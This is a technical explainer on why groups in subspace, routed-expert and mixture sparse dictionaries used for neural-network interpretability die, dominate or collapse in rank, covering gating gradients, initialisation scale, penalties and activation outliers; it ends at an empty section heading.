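# Dead and collapsed groups in subspace and mixture sparse dictionaries

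## What are group-structured dictionaries, and what counts as a dead or collapsed group?

A sparse dictionary is a learned collection of vectors, a few of which are added together to approximate each input. Researchers who study how neural networks work train these dictionaries on activations, the vectors that a network produces at one layer for each token of text or patch of an image. Each activation mixes many pieces of information, and researchers hope that each dictionary entry used to reconstruct it will represent something a person can recognise. In a group-structured dictionary, an entry is larger than one vector. It can be a small set of vectors that switch on and off together, a whole sub-dictionary, or a local region of activation space with its own centre and axes. Training can leave some of these groups permanently switched off, while others take over most of the inputs or stay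 active but use only a fraction of their dimensions.

### The ordinary sparse autoencoder

Most dictionaries of this kind come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two linear maps. The encoder turns an activation $x$ of $d$ numbers into scores for $M$ latents, with $M$ much larger than $d$. The decoder holds one direction in activation space for each latent and adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's value. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, write the common TopK version as

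$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}},$$

where $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is a learned offset. TopK leaves the $k$ largest scores alone and sets the rest to zero. Training lowers the squared reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$, which papers often convert into $R^2$, the fraction of the data's variance that the reconstruction accounts for. The selection rule is older than its use on language models: in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) it was the network's only non-linearity.

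Other SAEs get their sparsity from a penalty on the size of the latents. They need decoder directions of fixed length, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. TopK SAEs don't need this constraint, but *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) kept it because it slightly lowered the error.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines a dead feature as a dictionary element that never activates on any input. A latent whose score never reaches the top $k$ is dead in this sense and contributes to no reconstruction. Dead latents tend to stay dead because the reconstruction loss sends no gradient to the encoder weights of an inactive latent.

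### Why replace a direction with a subspace?

One direction per latent suits a feature that varies only in degree, but some features need more than one. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) showed that in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, days, months and years lie in order around circles. A point on a circle of radius $r$ needs two coordinates, $r\cos\theta$ and $r\sin\theta$.

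Suppose that only one latent may be active for the circle at a time. A latent pointing at angle $\varphi$ away from the true position leaves an error of at least $r\sin\varphi$. Twelve evenly spaced latents therefore leave an error of up to $r\sin 15^\circ$, or 26% of the radius, and keeping the error below 10% everywhere takes 32 latents. Two directions used together span the plane and reconstruct every point exactly. One latent per month would be enough to represent the twelve month names alone, but that dictionary would not encode that December is next to January.

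Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a general lower bound on the number of directions needed to represent a feature that fills a subspace of dimension $d_i$ with vectors of length $t$. If at most $k < d_i$ directions can be active for the feature, the number needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{(d_i-k)/k}$, under a mild condition on how richly the data cover the subspace. Once $k$ reaches $d_i$, a basis of $d_i$ directions is enough.

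They also looked for units that respond selectively to month names in Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model. They found 77 such latents in a published SAE and 8 such groups in their own dictionary. Each group has eight directions, so the groups use 64 directions in total, not many fewer than the SAE's 77. But there are only 8 separate pieces to find and put together, rather than 77.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *tiling* when many latents cover one curved feature in this way. It distinguishes shattering, where different latents respond to different patches of the curve, from dilution, where many redundant latents respond in changing combinations. Trained SAEs mostly showed dilution, which is harder to undo because the same latents do not reliably activate together.

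Compression is another argument for groups, because naming one group takes fewer bits than naming each of its directions. Dalili and Mahdavi's main GPT-2 dictionary has 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token. Recording which 20 are active takes about 179 bits, while recording any 120 single directions chosen from the same 24,576 would take about 1,090 bits. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) builds a full comparison on this idea by also counting the bits needed to describe the coordinates, the leftover error and the dictionary itself. On activations from the vision model DINOv3, groups of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions.

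### Three families of dictionary

Write $G$ for the number of groups, $b$ for the dimensions in each and $k$ for the number active per input. (Letters vary. Dalili and Mahdavi use $K$, $r$ and $s$, while Fel and colleagues use $b$ and $k$ in their main text but $k$ and $\ell$ for the same two quantities in the appendix.)

**Additive groups.** The reconstruction is a sum over a few active groups:

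$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in K(x)} z_g D_g, \qquad K(x) = \text{the } k \text{ groups with the largest } \lVert z_g \rVert_2 .$$

Here $D_g$ holds the $b$ decoder directions of group $g$, and $z_g$ holds its $b$ coordinates. Rotating the axes inside a group and rotating the coordinates to match leaves the sum unchanged, so the individual coordinates have no fixed meaning. The rule for $K(x)$, the norm gate, therefore uses only the length of $z_g$. The coordinates can be positive or negative. Forcing them to be non-negative, as many SAEs do, would confine each group to a cone instead of its whole subspace.

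Fel and colleagues call their models block-sparse featurizers and train three variants. The vanilla one computes the coordinates with a free linear encoder and then applies the norm gate. The Grassmannian variant makes the directions within each group orthonormal and reuses the decoder, transposed and scaled by one learned number, as the encoder. The group-lasso variant has a free encoder but no fixed $k$; it applies a block soft-threshold,

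$$\mathrm{sh}_\theta(z)_g = \max\!\Big(1 - \frac{\theta}{\lVert z_g\rVert_2},\, 0\Big)\, z_g ,$$

and adds a penalty on the summed group norms to the loss. With $\theta = 1$, a group of norm 0.8 goes to zero, while one of norm 4 keeps its direction and comes out with norm 3. The number of active groups then varies from input to input.

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAEs also use the norm gate, but add a penalty on the singular values of each group's combined encoder and decoder. The penalty is meant to let a group use fewer than $b$ dimensions when its feature has fewer. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) keeps the vanilla architecture and uses object labels during training to steer groups towards recognisable objects.

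**Routed experts.** The Switch SAE of Mudide and colleagues splits the dictionary into $N$ smaller TopK SAEs, the experts $E_1, \dots, E_N$. A router scores them and sends each activation to one:

$$\hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\, E_{i^*}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{pre}}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i p_i(x), \qquad p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\mathrm{r}}(x - b_{\mathrm{r}})\big).$$

The factor $p_{i^*}(x)$ lets gradients reach the router. Routing is mainly meant to save compute, since only one expert's encoder has to run for each input. An expert is a much bigger unit than a block of three or six directions. Mudide and colleagues divided 24,576 latents among 16 to 128 experts, so each expert held between 192 and 1,536 latents, all of which go unused if the router never picks that expert.

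**Mixtures.** A mixture model treats each activation as a draw from one of several local regions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fit mixtures of factor analyzers, a classical statistical model, to two language models, with up to 32,000 components of ten dimensions each. The density is

$$p(x) = \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}\big(x \mid \mu_j,\; W_j W_j^\top + \Psi\big),$$

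where component $j$ has weight $\pi_j$, centre $\mu_j$ and a local subspace spanned by the columns of $W_j$, and $\Psi$ is noise common to all components. From this Bayes' rule gives the responsibility of each component, the probability that it produced the activation at hand.

An additive dictionary sums contributions from several groups, so it can represent an activation that carries both a month and a language by adding a point on the month circle to a point in the language subspace. A mixture model instead treats each activation as coming from a single component. Its responsibilities sum to one and give the probability of each component, so they cannot represent two components being active together. To fit such data well, the mixture needs regions for the combinations, and could need sixty regions for twelve months in five languages. Fel and colleagues observed this effect on synthetic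 sums of known shapes, where the mixture recovered single features with an $R^2$ of 0.38, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for the block-sparse models.

The Switch SAE combines the two approaches by first choosing an expert and then summing latents within it. The failures below depend on how whole units (groups, components or experts) compete. An additive group that is active on every input uses only one of the $k$ places, while a component or expert that takes every input leaves none for the others.

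### Four failures and their measures

A **dead group** is one with a firing rate of zero over a stated window of data. The firing rate is the fraction of inputs in the window on which the group is active. For a routed expert, it is the fraction of inputs that the router sends to that expert. Mixtures need an extra convention because a Gaussian density is never exactly zero, so every component has some responsibility for every input. One workable choice is to count a component as dead if it never has the largest responsibility.

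A **dominant group** is active on far more inputs than the structure of the data warrants. Its share of inputs is the obvious measure, but a group may be active often and contribute little each time, so it helps to compute its share of reconstructed energy too:

$$e_g = \frac{\sum_x \lVert z_g(x) D_g \rVert^2}{\sum_h \sum_x \lVert z_h(x) D_h \rVert^2}.$$

Neither number alone is enough to call a group dominant, because a group that represents a feature present in every activation should always be active. We also need some idea of what the data contain, which is easy to get for synthetic data but hard to get for a language model's activations.

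**Rank collapse** concerns groups that do activate. Fel and colleagues collect the coordinates $z_g$ on the inputs where the group is active, compute their covariance, and divide its eigenvalues by their sum to get shares $q_1, \dots, q_b$. The effective rank and the utilization are then

$$r_g = \exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j \ln q_j\Big), \qquad u_g = \frac{r_g}{b}.$$

If the variance spreads evenly over all $b$ axes, the utilization is 1. If 98% of it lies on one axis of a three-dimensional group and 1% on each of the others, the effective rank is 1.12 and the utilization is 0.37. The minimum utilization is $1/b$, so 0.37 means near-total collapse at $b = 3$ but an effective rank of about 6 at $b = 16$.

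Low utilization can also be correct. A sixteen-dimensional group that covers a circle should leave most of its dimensions unused. The collapse that matters occurs when a group uses fewer dimensions than the data would fill, which utilization alone cannot show. Dalili and Mahdavi define "effective rank" differently, as the smallest number of singular values of a group's combined encoder and decoder whose squares make up 90% of the total sum of squares. Their measure describes the weights, while Fel and colleagues' describes the coordinates that real inputs produce, so the two should not be compared directly.

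**Group splitting** is the division of one feature among several groups. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, measure it on synthetic activations, each the sum of four out of 128 known features. For each feature, they count the groups needed to reconstruct its contribution with an $R^2$ above 0.8. Every feature needs one, two, or more than eight groups, and they score those that need more than eight as not recovered.

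Dalili and Mahdavi count the groups whose decoder directions together span 90% of a known feature's subspace. A 16-dimensional feature needs at least two groups of width eight. They measured an average of 2.1 in that case, so there was almost no splitting beyond the minimum.

Both counts need features that the experimenter knows in advance. On real images, Chang and Krutsylo use object labels instead. For each object category, they pick the group that best detects it and measure the percentage of image crops containing that object that the group responds to. For categories left out of the guidance, this was 66.1% with their guided groups and 59.2% with vanilla groups trained on the same labels, at a false-positive rate of about 5% for both. This test is weaker because an object category is only a stand-in for whatever feature the network uses.

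### A healthy average with two failed groups

Suppose the data contain four three-dimensional features, equally common, with two present in every input. Each group in a dictionary with four groups and $k = 2$ should then be active on half of the inputs. The invented figures below describe a dictionary that has gone wrong.

| Group | Firing rate | Share of reconstructed energy | Utilization | State |
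|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 58% | 0.97 | dominant |
| B | 54% | 22% | 0.93 | healthy |
| C | 46% | 20% | 0.91 | healthy |
| D | 0% | 0% | undefined | dead |
| Average | 50% | 25% | 0.94 (active groups) | |

The average firing rate is the same as a perfect dictionary's because the gate picks two of the four groups for every input, so the rates add up to 2 however the activity is divided among the groups. In general, when the gate picks $k$ of $G$ groups, the average is $k/G$. For 4,096 groups with 20 active it is 0.49%, whether every group is in use or half of them are dead. With a soft threshold the average can change, but it still doesn't show how the activity is spread.

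We could identify A and D from per-group firing rates, but not a rank collapse. If group C's coordinates shrank onto a single line, its utilization would drop to about a third while its firing rate stayed at 46%.

### Why published dead counts disagree

The number of units counted as dead depends first on how long a unit must be inactive. Dalili and Mahdavi treat a coordinate as dead if it has been inactive for the last 100 training steps on GPT-2, or 1,000 on Mistral-7B. At 4,096 tokens per step, that is about 410,000 or 4.1 million tokens. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), which studies ordinary SAEs, uses a window of 10 million activations. By that rule, at most 3 of a run's 16,384 latents were dead at the recorded checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests using an activation rate instead, where a rate below 0.01% may count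 as dead and the threshold is adapted to the case.

A unit can be dead under one of these rules and alive under another. For example, a unit that represents something rare might be active on one input in a million. If inputs were independent, its chance of being inactive throughout a window of $T$ inputs would be about $e^{-T/1{,}000{,}000}$.

| Rule | Window or threshold | Chance that the rare unit counts as dead |
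|---|---|---|
| Dalili and Mahdavi, GPT-2 | 410,000 tokens | 66% |
| Dalili and Mahdavi, Mistral-7B | 4.1 million tokens | 1.7% |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | 10 million activations | 0.005% |
| *Understanding AI from the Inside* | rate below 0.01% | nearly 100%, given enough data to measure the rate |

Rare topics come in bursts in real text, so long inactive stretches are more likely than this calculation, which assumes independence, implies. The count also depends on whether it is taken during or after training. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts latents that are zero on all held-out activations, which describes the finished dictionary, whereas a running count during training includes units that may become active again. This helps explain Dalili and Mahdavi's short window, which they use to decide which coordinates receive an auxiliary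 loss, an extra training term for inactive units.

The other choice is whether to count groups or coordinates. The norm gate passes all $b$ coordinates of a group or none of them, so apart from exact zeros the coordinates of a group die together. The dead percentage is therefore the same either way, but the raw counts differ by a factor of $b$. For example, 600 dead coordinates in groups of six are 100 dead groups. A coordinate that stays near zero whenever its group is active still counts as alive, so counting by coordinate does not help detect rank collapse. The choice matters more with routed experts. If 192 latents are dead in a dictionary of 128 experts, they could all belong to one expert that the router never picks, or they could be one or two latents in each expert, and the two cases need different repairs.

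Few papers report how many whole groups are dead. Fel and colleagues mention dead blocks when they describe their initialisation but give no number. Jerpelea and Ananthram report one dead block out of 8,192 in a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models at once, but don't state the window over which they checked for firing. If the window was long, a block that fired once in several million inputs would have counted as alive.

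## Why does a whole group stop activating?

A group stops activating when its norm is too small to pass the gate on any input. It then tends to stay inactive, because the gate keeps it out of the reconstruction and the reconstruction loss only changes groups that took part. The groups' initial scale, extra penalties in the loss and the shape of the activations help determine which groups die.

### No gradient through a closed gate

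Treat activations as row vectors and write the coordinates of group $g$ as $z_g = xW_g + c_g$, where $W_g$ holds its $b$ encoder directions and $c_g$ its biases. Let $m_g$ be 1 if the norm gate keeps the group for input $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. The reconstruction is $\hat{x} = \sum_g m_g z_g D_g$, the residual is $r = x - \hat{x}$ and the loss is $L = \lVert r \rVert^2$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial D_g} = -2\,m_g\, z_g^\top r, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_g} = -2\,m_g\, x^\top \big(r D_g^\top\big), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c_g} = -2\,m_g\, r D_g^\top .$$

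All three gradients contain the factor $m_g$, so when the gate drops a group, its decoder, encoder and biases all receive exactly zero gradient. The gate adds no gradient of its own, because $m_g$ is constant except at a tie between two groups, where it jumps. Swapping one group for another at that point might greatly improve the reconstruction, but the derivative on either side of the jump does not reflect the improvement.

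Each training step averages these gradients over a batch, so groups that activate less often get less training signal. In Dalili and Mahdavi's main GPT-2 dictionary, a group with the average firing rate learns from about 20 tokens per step. A group with a hundredth of that rate learns from about one token every five steps, and a dead group learns from none.

In Fel and colleagues' Grassmannian variant, the encoder and decoder share $D_g$, and both uses are multiplied by $m_g$. The learned scale still receives gradient from the active groups, but this cannot help a dead group because the scale multiplies every norm by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

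The block soft-threshold replaces the ranking with a cutoff $\theta_g$, which Fel and colleagues learn separately for each group. Write $n_g = \lVert z_g \rVert_2$ for the group norm and $u_g = z_g / n_g$ for the direction of the coordinates. The derivative of the thresholded coordinates with respect to $z_g$ is

$$J_g = \begin{cases} \Big(1 - \dfrac{\theta_g}{n_g}\Big) I + \dfrac{\theta_g}{n_g}\, u_g^\top u_g, & n_g > \theta_g, \\[2mm] 0, & n_g < \theta_g . \end{cases}$$

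Below the threshold, neither the group nor its threshold receives any gradient, so training cannot lower the threshold to reactivate the group. Above the threshold, the gradient passes in full along $u_g$ but is multiplied by $1 - \theta_g/n_g$ in the other $b-1$ directions. With $\theta_g = 1$, that factor is 0.75 at a norm of 4 and only 0.09 at a norm of 1.1. A group that barely clears its threshold can therefore still grow or shrink, but it learns very slowly where in its subspace an input should lie. A single latent doesn't have this problem because it has only one direction.

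The sparsity penalty pushes active groups towards the cutoff. For an active group it equals $\lambda(n_g - \theta_g)$, so gradient descent lowers the norm $n_g$ and raises the threshold $\theta_g$ until the opposing gradient from the reconstruction loss is equally large. Fel and colleagues limit this pressure by applying the penalty only while the number of active groups exceeds their target.

The two gates differ in how a dead group might return. The norm gate ranks groups against each other, so a dead group can re-enter the top $k$ without changing if the norms of other groups fall. Under the soft-threshold, whether a group activates depends on its own encoder and threshold, which have both stopped changing. If no activation in the data takes the group over its threshold, only an extra term in the loss can revive it.

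### How early winners pull ahead

An active group usually becomes better at reconstructing the inputs it receives. To see whether it also becomes more likely to win them, consider one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the encoder and biases, using input $x$. At some other input $x'$, the group's coordinates change by

$$\Delta z_g(x') = 2\eta\,\big(x \cdot x' + 1\big)\, r D_g^\top .$$

At $x$ itself, the coordinates move in the direction that reduces the residual. The group's norm grows and its lead widens if it was contributing too little, but if it was contributing too much, its norm shrinks and another group may overtake it. The feedback that keeps other groups from being selected therefore depends on whether norms are too small or too large at the start of training.

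Suppose groups A and B have the same fixed, orthonormal decoder directions, only the group with the larger coordinates is active, and each update closes a tenth of the gap between the active group's coordinates and their ideal values. If A starts at 0.50 times the ideal and B at 0.45, A is active every time. It reaches 0.83 after ten updates, while B stays at 0.45 permanently. If they start at 1.50 and 1.46 instead, the first update lowers A to 1.45, just below B, so B is active next. They then alternate, and both approach the ideal.

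B would be redundant in this example, so its death would do no harm. But dictionaries start with thousands of groups that have not yet specialised, and a group that loses its first few contests misses the chance to learn something else. Consistent with the example, Fel and colleagues report that scaling the encoder of their vanilla model so that norms start at the right order of magnitude removes most dead blocks.

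Liu, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) gave the clearest early description of this feedback in *Towards A Unified View of Sparse Feed-Forward Network*. They divided some of a language model's feed-forward layers into blocks and activated only a few blocks per token. They warned that if one block receives gradients while the others get little or none, the model will end up always selecting that block.

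One of their designs resembles a norm gate. It has no separate router and ranks the blocks by the average of their own hidden values. Ranking by average absolute value, which is even closer to a norm, worked nearly as well, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.67 against 15.56. Without a loss to balance the load, both this design and a version that needs less compute, which ranks blocks by the average of their input weights, used some blocks far more than others.

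These models still performed well despite heavy imbalance. With blocks of 4,096 units, the lower-compute version reached a perplexity of 16.44 without balancing, while a standard routed model with balancing reached 16.45. The results show that selecting blocks by their own activations can produce lopsided use. But Liu and colleagues trained their blocks to predict text, so we can't infer how many groups would die in a dictionary trained to reconstruct activations. A softmax router adds another way for groups to collapse, because its scores both select experts and scale their outputs.

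### Why the dimensions die together, and why scale matters more in larger groups

The single factor $m_g$ multiplies the gradients of all $b$ encoder and decoder directions in a group, so they all stop learning together, even those that would have been useful alone. In an ordinary SAE, by contrast, six latents that cover one feature can die separately. If each died independently with a probability of 10%, all six would die in only one case in a million.

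Larger groups are also more sensitive to differences in scale. Suppose the coordinates of a normal group are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation 1, and those of a weaker group have standard deviation $s < 1$. The squared norm of the normal group then follows a chi-squared distribution with $b$ degrees of freedom. Choose the cutoff $c_b$ on the squared norm so that the normal group passes it on 2% of inputs. The weaker group passes with probability

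$$P(b, s) = \Pr\!\big(\chi^2_b > c_b / s^2\big), \qquad \text{where } \Pr\!\big(\chi^2_b > c_b\big) = 0.02 .$$

For $b = 2$ this is $0.02^{1/s^2}$, so halving the scale reduces 2% to $0.02^4$, or 1.6 in 10 million. The table covers other group sizes. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured on a trained dictionary.

| Dimensions per group, $b$ | Cutoff on the norm | Pass rate at 80% scale | Pass rate at half scale |
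|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.36% | 3.3 in a million |
| 2 | 2.80 | 0.22% | 1.6 in 10 million |
| 3 | 3.14 | 0.15% | 1.5 in 100 million |
| 6 | 3.88 | 0.065% | 4.2 in 100 billion |
| 8 | 4.26 | 0.041% | 1.4 in a trillion |

Dalili and Mahdavi trained on 300 million GPT-2 tokens. Over that many tokens, a half-scale single latent would pass the cutoff about 980 times and a half-scale group of three about four times. A half-scale group of six would almost certainly never pass it, so it would learn nothing from the reconstruction loss.

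A whole group can stop activating because a sum of many squares varies less, relative to its average, than a single square does. The typical norm of a group with $b$ coordinates grows roughly as $\sqrt{b}$, while its spread across inputs stays close to 0.7. A single weak latent occasionally reaches an extreme value by chance, but a weak group would need several of its coordinates to be large at once.

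The formula underestimates how often a group activates once it has learned a feature. Such a group has small coordinates most of the time and large ones when its feature appears, so its norm has a much heavier tail than the formula assumes. The formula fits best at the start of training, before groups specialise, and for groups that never specialise.

Random initialisation alone does not produce half-scale groups. The length of a random Gaussian vector with 768 dimensions, the same number as a GPT-2 activation, varies by only about 2.6%, and averaging over six directions reduces the variation further. A large difference in scale has to develop later, as it did between A and B, or come from the penalties and data described below.

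A group can also stop activating because the gate ranks groups by the norm of their coordinates, which depends on how the decoder is scaled. Halving a group's coordinates and doubling its decoder directions leaves the reconstruction the same but halves that norm. Two equally useful groups can therefore have very different chances of activating. Fel and colleagues limit the scale of each decoder block because, they note, drifting norms would otherwise corrupt the selection.

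### Penalties that keep acting on inactive groups

A dead group's weights stop changing if reconstruction is the only term in the loss. A penalty on the weights can make matters worse by continuing to shrink them with no reconstruction gradient to counteract it.

Dalili and Mahdavi's penalty on singular values is of this kind:

$$\lambda_{\dim} \sum_{g=1}^{G} \lVert D_g E_g \rVert_* ,$$

where $E_g$ is the group's encoder and the nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. (They write vectors as columns, so the decoder comes first in the product.) The sum runs over every group, active or not. Training also rescales each decoder direction to length 1, so the penalty cannot shrink the decoder. It can turn the decoder directions towards one another, but any loss of overall size has to come from the encoder, and the gate ranks groups by the size of the encoder's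 output.

In the simplest case, the decoder directions are orthonormal and the encoder directions are orthogonal. The penalty is then $\lambda_{\dim}$ times the sum of the encoder directions' lengths, so it shortens each direction by $\eta\lambda_{\dim}$ per step of plain gradient descent. The reconstruction loss counteracts this shrinkage in an active group but gives a dead group no gradient, so under these two terms alone the lengths in a dead group fall steadily to zero.

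Dalili and Mahdavi's optimiser, Adam, could make this faster because it divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. If the penalty supplies the only gradient, the step size depends mainly on the learning rate and hardly at all on $\lambda_{\dim}$. An encoder direction of length 1 in 768 dimensions has entries of about 0.036. At their GPT-2 learning rate of 0.0004, those entries would reach zero in roughly 90 steps, once the larger gradients from the group's active period had faded from the average. The fading could take thousands of steps, but the whole run has about 73,000.

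This account is an inference from the objective, not a measured effect on groups. In the published runs, the auxiliary loss for inactive coordinates counteracts the shrinkage. On GPT-2, it covers at most the 384 dead coordinates with the largest values for each token, equivalent to 64 whole groups. If more than 64 groups were dead, those that had shrunk the most would tend to miss out on the auxiliary loss too.

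Some of this shrinkage is intended. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that, for data containing a single feature, with one group active at a time and a moderate penalty, the best solution uses one group for almost every input. The penalty then favours setting the spare groups to zero, which does no harm. But the same penalty can also shrink a group that is inactive only because it started badly.

The closest measurement is of single latents rather than groups. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on image embeddings and added a penalty on the activations of latents outside the top $k$. The penalty normally exempted any latent that no image in the current batch of 2,048 activated. They repeated the runs without this exemption and counted the latents that never activated on the test images. The table shows the results for one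 of their two penalties, on embeddings from the image model CLIP.

| Active latents, $k$ | Dataset | Dead with the exemption | Dead without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | ImageNet | 25 | 933 |
| 32 | Open Images | 40 | 2,514 |
| 64 | ImageNet | 1 | 269 |
| 64 | Open Images | 2 | 837 |
| 128 | ImageNet | 0 | 24 |
| 128 | Open Images | 0 | 423 |

In the worst case, penalising inactive latents killed 31% of the dictionary, even though the training objective included an auxiliary loss for dead latents. The effect was smaller at larger $k$ and disappeared in some runs on a different image model. These are single runs, but the difference is far too large to be noise.

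The result makes it more plausible that the nuclear norm keeps dead groups dead, but it doesn't show how strong this effect is. Jacquier and colleagues penalised activations, and their penalty doesn't act on a latent for inputs where the latent's score is negative. The nuclear norm acts on the weights and stops only when they reach zero. A direct test would train the same group dictionary twice, once with the nuclear norm penalty on all groups and once with it only on groups active in the current batch, and count the dead groups in each.

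### Activations with a large average

The data may put some groups at a disadvantage before training begins. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the same ordinary SAE configuration left almost no latents dead on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. In the models with many dead latents, a few activation dimensions had large values that barely changed between inputs.

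To see why this matters, split a latent's score into a constant part and a part that depends on the input:

$$w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{varies}},$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. Suppose one dimension is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on that dimension gets a constant boost of 10 and is positive on every input. With a weight of −0.01 it is always negative, so an SAE that sets negative scores to zero never uses it. Among the positive latents, those with the largest constant part take the top $k$ places every time, and the others die despite their positive scores.

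The paper measures severity by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each dimension. For randomly initialised latents and Gaussian variation, it derives the approximate fractions

$$P(\text{always negative}) = \Phi\!\Big(\!-\frac{C}{\gamma}\Big), \qquad P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\Big(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\Big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $t_k$ is the score that only a fraction $k/M$ of the $M$ latents exceeds, and $C$ is about 4.26 for a check over 100,000 inputs. Across 454 model-layer combinations, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for the first kind of death and 0.89 for the second. Subtracting the average activation cut the initial death rate from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to near zero on the protein model ESM3, which supports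 the causal claim.

Some of these latents revive during training, at very different speeds. In synthetic data with $\gamma = 20$, latents that had only been outscored by others revived within about 200,000 steps, as the active latents' scores fell. Latents whose scores were always negative revived only after the SAE's shared bias had learned the average activation, and they never revived when that bias was frozen. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

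The paper's experiments use ordinary SAEs, so we have to infer what happens to groups from the mechanism. A norm gate accepts negative coordinates, so a group pointing directly away from the average has as large a norm as one pointing towards it, and the first kind of death disappears. The second remains, because the groups with the largest constant part $\lVert \mu W_g \rVert$ win on every input, whatever the sign of that part. The groups that lose are likely to be those nearly perpendicular to the average, whose norms would also be the most informative about the individual input.

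Adapting the paper's approximation to norms gives a rough estimate that about 97% of groups would be dead at initialisation, for 4,096 groups of six with 20 active and $\gamma = 8$. The same approximation gives 98% for single latents at the same sparsity. Both figures are probably too high for real data, because heavy tails keep some units from dying. ESM3's middle layer, for example, has a $\gamma$ of about 8, and its measured rate was 83%. Grouping still seems to offer little protection at initialisation.

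It may help later, because the remaining kind of death is the one from which groups revived quickly. A large average also strengthens the feedback between groups. The change in a group's coordinates at a new input $x'$ is proportional to $x \cdot x' + 1$, and two typical activations have a cosine similarity of about $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$, which is 0.98 at $\gamma = 8$. An update on one input therefore changes the group's coordinates by nearly the same amount on all other inputs, so a group that wins early can gain an advantage on all of them at once.

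Existing group results give little evidence about which effect is stronger. Dalili and Mahdavi ran their main comparison on GPT-2, which has a $\gamma$ below 1 and few dead latents even in ordinary SAEs. DINOv3, which Fel and colleagues studied, would be more informative because the outlier paper lists it among its worst cases. Fel and colleagues rescale its activations before training, but rescaling alone doesn't change $\gamma$. Severity also varies widely between layers, so a fair test would have to measure $\gamma$ on the same activations used to train the groups.

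### Activations that fill few dimensions

Latents can also die because the activations vary mostly within a small part of the space. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, using an effective rank based on the entropy of the singular values. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the other activations they examined. In a published set of SAEs for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, those trained on activations with lower effective rank had more dead latents. These activations included every attention output and the outputs of the last two feed-forward layers.

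The number of dead latents fell sharply when the latents were initialised within the directions where the data vary. This suggests that the mismatch itself causes latents to die, whereas a correlation across layers could have other causes. The gradient formula shows how the mismatch could arise. Every update to $W_g$ is a multiple of an input $x$, so training can only change the encoder within the space that the inputs span. An active group's weights grow in that space, while an inactive group keeps its random starting direction, which points partly where the data hardly vary.

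In an idealised case, the variance is spread evenly over 60% of the dimensions and is zero elsewhere. The coordinates of a randomly directed group are then $\sqrt{0.6}$, or 77%, as large as those of a group whose encoder has the same length but lies entirely within the occupied dimensions. By the earlier calculation, if the aligned group passes a cutoff on 2% of inputs, the random group would pass it on 0.27% for $b = 1$, but only 0.033% for $b = 6$. If the idealisation is roughly right, low-dimensional data should reduce activation more for larger groups. This prediction is untested, since Wang and colleagues tested ordinary SAEs and related single-direction methods.

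The outlier paper found a more extreme form of the same cause. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 principal components (the directions of greatest variance) hold 99% of the variance. Subtracting the average still left 73% of latents dead at initialisation and about 58% after training. Rescaling the components to equal variance left no dead latents.

The two papers differ on how concentrated the data must be before many latents die. The outlier paper predicts substantial death after centring only when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimensions, whereas Wang and colleagues found 87% of latents dead at around 60%. Part of the gap probably comes from how effective rank is defined, since the outlier paper calculates it from the eigenvalues of the covariance, which are squared singular values and therefore look more concentrated. The 87% figure also comes from a dictionary of a million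 latents, while some of the outlier paper's runs used 8,192. A single threshold is therefore unlikely to apply to groups.

With data as concentrated as Evo1's, a single group of six could represent all four components, which one latent cannot, and reconstruct 99% of the variance alone. The remaining groups would explain only the last 1%, with norms about a tenth as large. Under a norm gate with small $k$, the first group would be active on nearly every input, and most of the others might rarely activate.

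## How can a group stay active and still fail?

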